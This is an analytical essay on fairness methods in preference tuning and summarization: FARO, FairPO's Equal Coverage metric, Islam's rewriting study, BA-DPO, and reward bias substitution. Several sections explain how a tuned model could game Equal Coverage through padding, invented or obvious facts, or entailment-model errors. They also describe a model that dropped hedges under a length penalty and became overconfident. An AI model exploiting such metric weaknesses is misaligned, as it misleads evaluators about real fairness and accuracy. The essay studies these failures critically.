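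Researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people with known demographics, and had the models choose answers on BBQ. The table shows the models' bias scores on questions that don't give enough information to determine the answer. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
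| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, by 5% to 54%. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in most cases, and Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on these questions rose by up to 4.4 points. But the table compares the original language model with a reward model trained on PRISM. Without an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fairness limits.

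Choi and colleagues also used the reward models for reranking. Each language model wrote ten responses to prompts about people from many groups, and the reward model picked one. With Gemma, the average toxicity of the picked responses was 19% to 46% of that of responses taken directly from the model. Reranking made little difference with the other two models, where the figure was between 91% and almost 100%.

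The paper also argues mathematically that a language model tuned with a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one tuned with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. That guarantee is hard to apply to the content of answers because the limits concern how well the reward model predicts each group's preferences. If men and women both preferred stereotyped answers, a reward model could predict their choices equally well, satisfy every limit, and still reward stereotypes.

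Developers can add FARO to DPO by replacing $p$ with $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin between the chosen and rejected outputs. The penalty then discourages the model from learning one group's preferences much better than another's. The BBQ and toxicity results come from reward models, so they do not test this version. In summarisation, a developer could use it to check that the model learns equally well from sets of mostly negative reviews and sets of mostly positive ones. It would not replace Equal Coverage, because a model could learn equally well from both kinds of set even if a poor scoring method had ranked the pairs.

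## Does a better fairness score mean a fairer summary?

In FairPO, a program picks the chosen and rejected summaries by Equal Coverage (EC), and Li and colleagues then judge the tuned models mainly by EC and Coverage Parity (CP). CP is not an independent check, because both scores use the same coverage probabilities from an entailment model. A model might therefore learn to write summaries that score well on both but don't look balanced to a reader.

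Li and colleagues tested the models on documents kept out of training, so the gains can't come from memorised summaries. They also didn't filter the test summaries by EC, so an improvement was not guaranteed. But the training and test sets come from the same collections, cover the same topics and are scored by the same program. If the entailment model often misses support for a certain kind of sentence, it will do so in the test summaries too, and a summarising model that has learned to exploit this weakness will still score well.

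The human test is better evidence. Raters preferred FairPO's summaries to DPO's by 18 pairs to 9. They read the reviews themselves and counted distinct opinions, whereas EC averages over reviews, so the two methods can give different results. Suppose ten buyers say a kettle boils fast, nine say the lid leaks and one says the handle gets hot. A summary with only the first two points has an EC of about 0.02, which is nearly perfect. By the raters' method it leans positive, because it mentions all of the praise and only half of the complaints.

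However, the raters never saw the untuned models' summaries and had to use the prescribed counting method, without considering coherence or factuality. A rater who thought a dangerous fault deserved more space than a pretty colour had to ignore that opinion.

The quality check tests whether the model became fairer by writing worse summaries. Prometheus 2, which was not used to choose the pairs, compared the summaries on quality, not fairness, and preferred FairPO's to the untuned model's slightly more often than not.

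Scoring the test summaries again with another entailment model would be an easy extra check. Li and colleagues did this with DeBERTa and ALBERT in their earlier study of untuned models, but their FairPO results include no such comparison. If the gains shrank under those two models, part of the gains would come from quirks of the original entailment model.

### A test with independent evaluators

In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam tests whether an improvement on one measure of bias shows up on another. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote the test texts, which are climate messages for different audiences. The messages form 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 pairs for different age groups, with six age pairs from each of 330 sets of four messages, one per age group.

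Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote messages to make the two in a pair more alike, and DeepSeek V3.1 decided which rewrites to accept. Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B then rated how much the messages in each final pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Neither was told the intended audiences or which messages Qwen had changed. Islam calls the average of these ratings framing disparity.

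In one experiment, the rewriting aimed only to close the gap on a persuasion index that measures agency, certainty and commands, taken from Islam's earlier work. Islam tried editing words by fixed rules, accepting all of Qwen's rewrites, and accepting only the rewrites that met limits on the index and on changes to the wording. The table shows the change in framing disparity, where positive numbers mean that the messages became less alike.

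| Method | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Olmo | Age, Gemma | Age, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits by rule | +0.053 | +0.063 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| All Qwen rewrites | +0.090 | +0.103 | +0.068 | +0.094 |
| Filtered Qwen rewrites | +0.033 | +0.046 | +0.027 | +0.038 |

All three methods reduced the gap on the index. The word edits cut it by more than half, from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age, but both evaluators found that the messages had grown further apart. A developer who checked only the index would have reported that the bias had fallen.

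The index fails to measure warmth. The original messages for men used more certain language, those for women used warmer words, and warmth also rose with the age of the audience. Evening out certainty would not change the difference in warmth. This could explain why some disparity remained, but not why it increased. Islam also found that some rewrites were unnatural or more persuasive than the originals, which could have added new differences.

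The results were better when DeepSeek selected rewrites by framing disparity itself. In the simplest version, Qwen rewrote the message with the lower index score, and the rewrite replaced the original only if it reduced DeepSeek's rating of the disparity. Gemma's ratings then fell by 0.010 for gender, which could be chance, and by 0.016 for age. Olmo's fell by 0.028 for gender and 0.016 for age. The reductions were larger when Qwen could rewrite either message, mostly because this changed more pairs.

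These gains are tiny on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them. It is also uncertain how well the evaluators measure fairness. Gemma and Olmo gave the same rating only 25% to 69% of the time, depending on the measure. A single human annotator rated 160 pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the models' ratings (0.21 to 0.35).

Islam's study is about rewriting finished messages, not tuning a model, and its groups are the people the messages address. EC is also harder to satisfy by accident than the persuasion index, because swapping a few words can change the index, while EC depends on which documents support each fact. But if tuning introduces a flaw, it can affect every summary the model writes afterwards. We therefore can't use Islam's figures to predict how FairPO would do on an independent measure, but they are a good reason to use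 one.

### How could a summary get a low EC without being fair?

A summary that no source supports has a perfect EC. If a model summarised the kettle reviews as "This umbrella folds neatly", every coverage probability would be about zero. Each group's average would then equal the overall average, so every gap in the formula would be zero.

The same problem occurs in milder forms. If every coverage probability shrinks by a factor $t$, EC shrinks by the same factor:

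$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,t\,p(d,s)-t\,p(d,s\mid a=k)\,\big|=t\cdot EC(D,S)$$

Padding has a similar effect. If a summary has $m$ facts and the model adds another that all the groups support equally, or that none of them supports, each gap is multiplied by $m/(m+1)$. The table shows the effect on the earlier kettle example, in which four positive reviews say it boils fast and two negative ones are about the lid and the handle.

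| Facts in the summary | Average coverage | EC | EC divided by average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boils fast, lid leaks | 0.375 | 0.1125 | 0.30 |
| Same, plus "it plays music" (no review supports this) | 0.250 | 0.0750 | 0.30 |
| Same, plus "it is for boiling water" (every review supports this) | 0.550 | 0.0750 | 0.14 |
| Same, plus "the handle gets hot" | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "it plays music" | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

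Adding either the invented fact or the obvious one lowers EC by a third, although the shopper learns nothing about the hot handle from either. Dividing EC by average coverage removes the benefit of adding the invented fact, but not the benefit of adding the obvious one.

*Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) introduces a score that measures how many reviews support each sentence of a summary. It gives no credit for a sentence that follows from "I bought a" plus the product's name, so an obvious statement such as "It is for boiling water" would get none. A developer could remove such sentences before calculating EC.

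Some sentences that lower EC in this way are important for shoppers to read, such as "Opinions are split", which opened the balanced summary of the card reader. The program compares each fact with one review at a time, and no single reviewer writes that opinions are split, so the sentence adds almost nothing to either group's coverage and narrows the gap between them. "Reviews are generally positive" may get more support from happy reviewers than from unhappy ones, which would widen the gap. Summaries that call the reviews mixed could therefore get better EC scores, whether or not the reviews are mixed.

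Li and colleagues print too few summaries to show whether this happens. For the Toshiba tablet, the DPO summary began with "generally positive" and the FairPO summary with "mixed". For a bed topper, the FairPO summary was the more positive one, with "rave reviews" where the DPO summary had "generally well-received". The FairPO summary of the hair-removal product ends with the generic caveat that it "may not be suitable for all purposes".

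Nobody has shown that FairPO makes summaries vaguer or less accurate, and a large change is unlikely for three reasons. The original model generated all the summaries in the pairs from real documents, so the chosen summaries are unlikely to be absurd. The reference model in the loss also helps keep the tuned model from drifting far. And if the tuned summaries had become much vaguer or less accurate, Prometheus 2 would probably have given them lower scores for relevance or factuality.

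A small increase in padding is harder to rule out. Adding one piece of padding to a summary of eight facts would lower both EC and CP by 11%, which is close to the 12% by which FairPO lowered Llama's EC. But FairPO lowered CP by 62% to 73%, so padding cannot account for most of that improvement.

Average coverage would help settle the question. If it stayed the same after tuning while EC fell, unsupported statements would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. The program calculates this average to compute EC, but the published FairPO results do not include it.

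### Errors by the entailment model

Li and colleagues knew of no dataset for checking the entailment model on reviews or tweets, but one for reviews had existed since 2023. To build it, Malon took sentences from human-written summaries of reviews of 60 Amazon products and paired each sentence with each of the eight reviews its summary was based on, making 1,920 pairs. Three crowd workers judged whether the review in each pair mostly implied the sentence, and the majority answer became the label. Individual workers agreed with the majority 92% of the time.

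Malon then tested several automatic methods against these judgements. The best was a RoBERTa-large model trained on the same collection of sentence pairs as Li and colleagues' model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it was given the whole review than when it was given single sentences, which supports Li and colleagues' choice of 100-word chunks. Their model may also make fewer mistakes than Malon's, because they split each summary into single facts first.

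RoBERTa reached 80% only when Malon counted any probability above 0.04 as support. Many reviews that people thought supported a sentence must therefore have received low probabilities. EC uses the probabilities without a threshold, so a review that supports a fact but receives a probability of 0.05 counts as almost uncovered.

If the model underestimated support equally for every group, EC would be too low but would often still rank the summaries correctly. Unequal errors are more harmful. Suppose half of the reviewers say a kettle boils fast, the other half say the lid leaks, and the summary reports both points. If the model gives 0.9 for each match with praise but only 0.6 for each match with a complaint, the groups' coverage probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30. EC is then 0.075, close to the average for an untuned summarizer on Amazon reviews, even though the summary is balanced. Training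 on such scores would push the summarizer to give complaints too much space. Malon's figures combine praise and complaints, so they don't show whether real errors are this uneven.

The risk is probably greater for tweets, which are shorter and often depend on hashtags or irony. On the tweets labelled left, centre and right, DeBERTa's and ALBERT's CP rankings of the language models were largely similar, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but RoBERTa's matched neither, so it may be the least reliable of the three there.

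### Errors in the group labels

A wrong label can make a group look well covered when it isn't. In the kettle example, suppose the buyer who complained about the hot handle had given four stars, so the program counts the review as positive. The positive group then has five reviews with an average coverage probability of 0.36, and the negative group has one, at 0.45. EC falls from 0.1125 to 0.045, although the summary is the same. The negative group now counts as overrepresented, so FairPO's weights could push the model in the wrong direction.

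Labels can mislead even when each one is reasonable. Suppose four happy buyers of a camera praise its pictures but say its battery runs down quickly, and four unhappy buyers complain only about the battery. The summary "The battery runs down quickly" covers all eight reviews, so its EC is zero. But it contains no praise, so human raters would say it leans negative.

Splitting each review into separate opinions and labelling those would avoid this problem, but star ratings would no longer be enough, so the developer would need a classifier or human annotators. For political tweets, the rule that combines up to 12 facets into one label is another source of error.

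### One attribute and one kind of text at a time

Li and colleagues tuned and tested each model on one collection at a time, so their results don't show whether a model tuned on product reviews would summarize political tweets more fairly. They leave to future work the task of improving fairness across several domains and social attributes at once.

A tuned model could even treat some texts less fairly. In the earlier tests, all 13 untuned models favoured tweets that supported a target, but with news they favoured articles that disputed a claim. A model tuned on the tweets might learn to give more space to opposition in general, which would make it favour the disputing articles even more when it summarised news.

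There is also little evidence on whether reducing bias on one attribute reduces it on another. The closest evidence comes from *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which deals with biases in the people who rank the pairs. In its experiment, each response ended with a name that suggested both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, most of them built to prefer women's names and names common among Black Americans, then chose between responses.

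Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\theta\,(\delta_c-\delta_r)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the usual margin. $\delta_c$ is 1 if the chosen response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta_r$ is the same for the rejected response. The parameter $\theta$ is learned during training and estimates how strongly annotators favour the attribute. If they chose a response partly because of its name, $\theta$ can account for that part of the choice, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. With two attributes, each has its own $\theta$.

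The table shows the average probability that a small Qwen model would sign with each kind of name.

| Training | Woman's name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO, correcting both attributes | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Bias-Adjusted DPO, correcting gender only | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Correcting for gender alone left the racial preference in place and removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names. Every name signals both race and gender, and the model learned to favour the names of Black women, so the uncorrected racial preference brought back much of the gender preference. This result comes from a single training run with artificial biases, but the mechanism could apply to summaries. Reviewers who dislike a product may also differ from other reviewers in dialect, age or country. FairPO balances only the attribute the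 developer has labelled, and any effect on other attributes would go unnoticed.

### Can reducing one bias increase another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that correcting one fault can make a model exploit another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

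The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length, and a model trained to be brief leaves them out. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift. When they trained a model with a strong penalty for length, its answers shrank to 138 tokens, but after adjusting for length, 70% of them contained formatting such as headings and bullet points, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

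Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably detect this problem. A correction that removes the bias, one that moves it elsewhere and one that overcorrects can all get the same results, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine what the model writes after training and measure features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

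FairPO does not subtract a feature from a reward, so the proof does not apply to it directly. Li and colleagues also did part of what Lamparth and colleagues recommend by scoring the tuned models' summaries and checking three other qualities. But they did not report changes in confidence, tone or fairness on other attributes. A tuned model could, for instance, cover left-wing and right-wing articles equally but describe one side's politicians more harshly than the articles do. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, prompts did little to reduce this kind of distortion.
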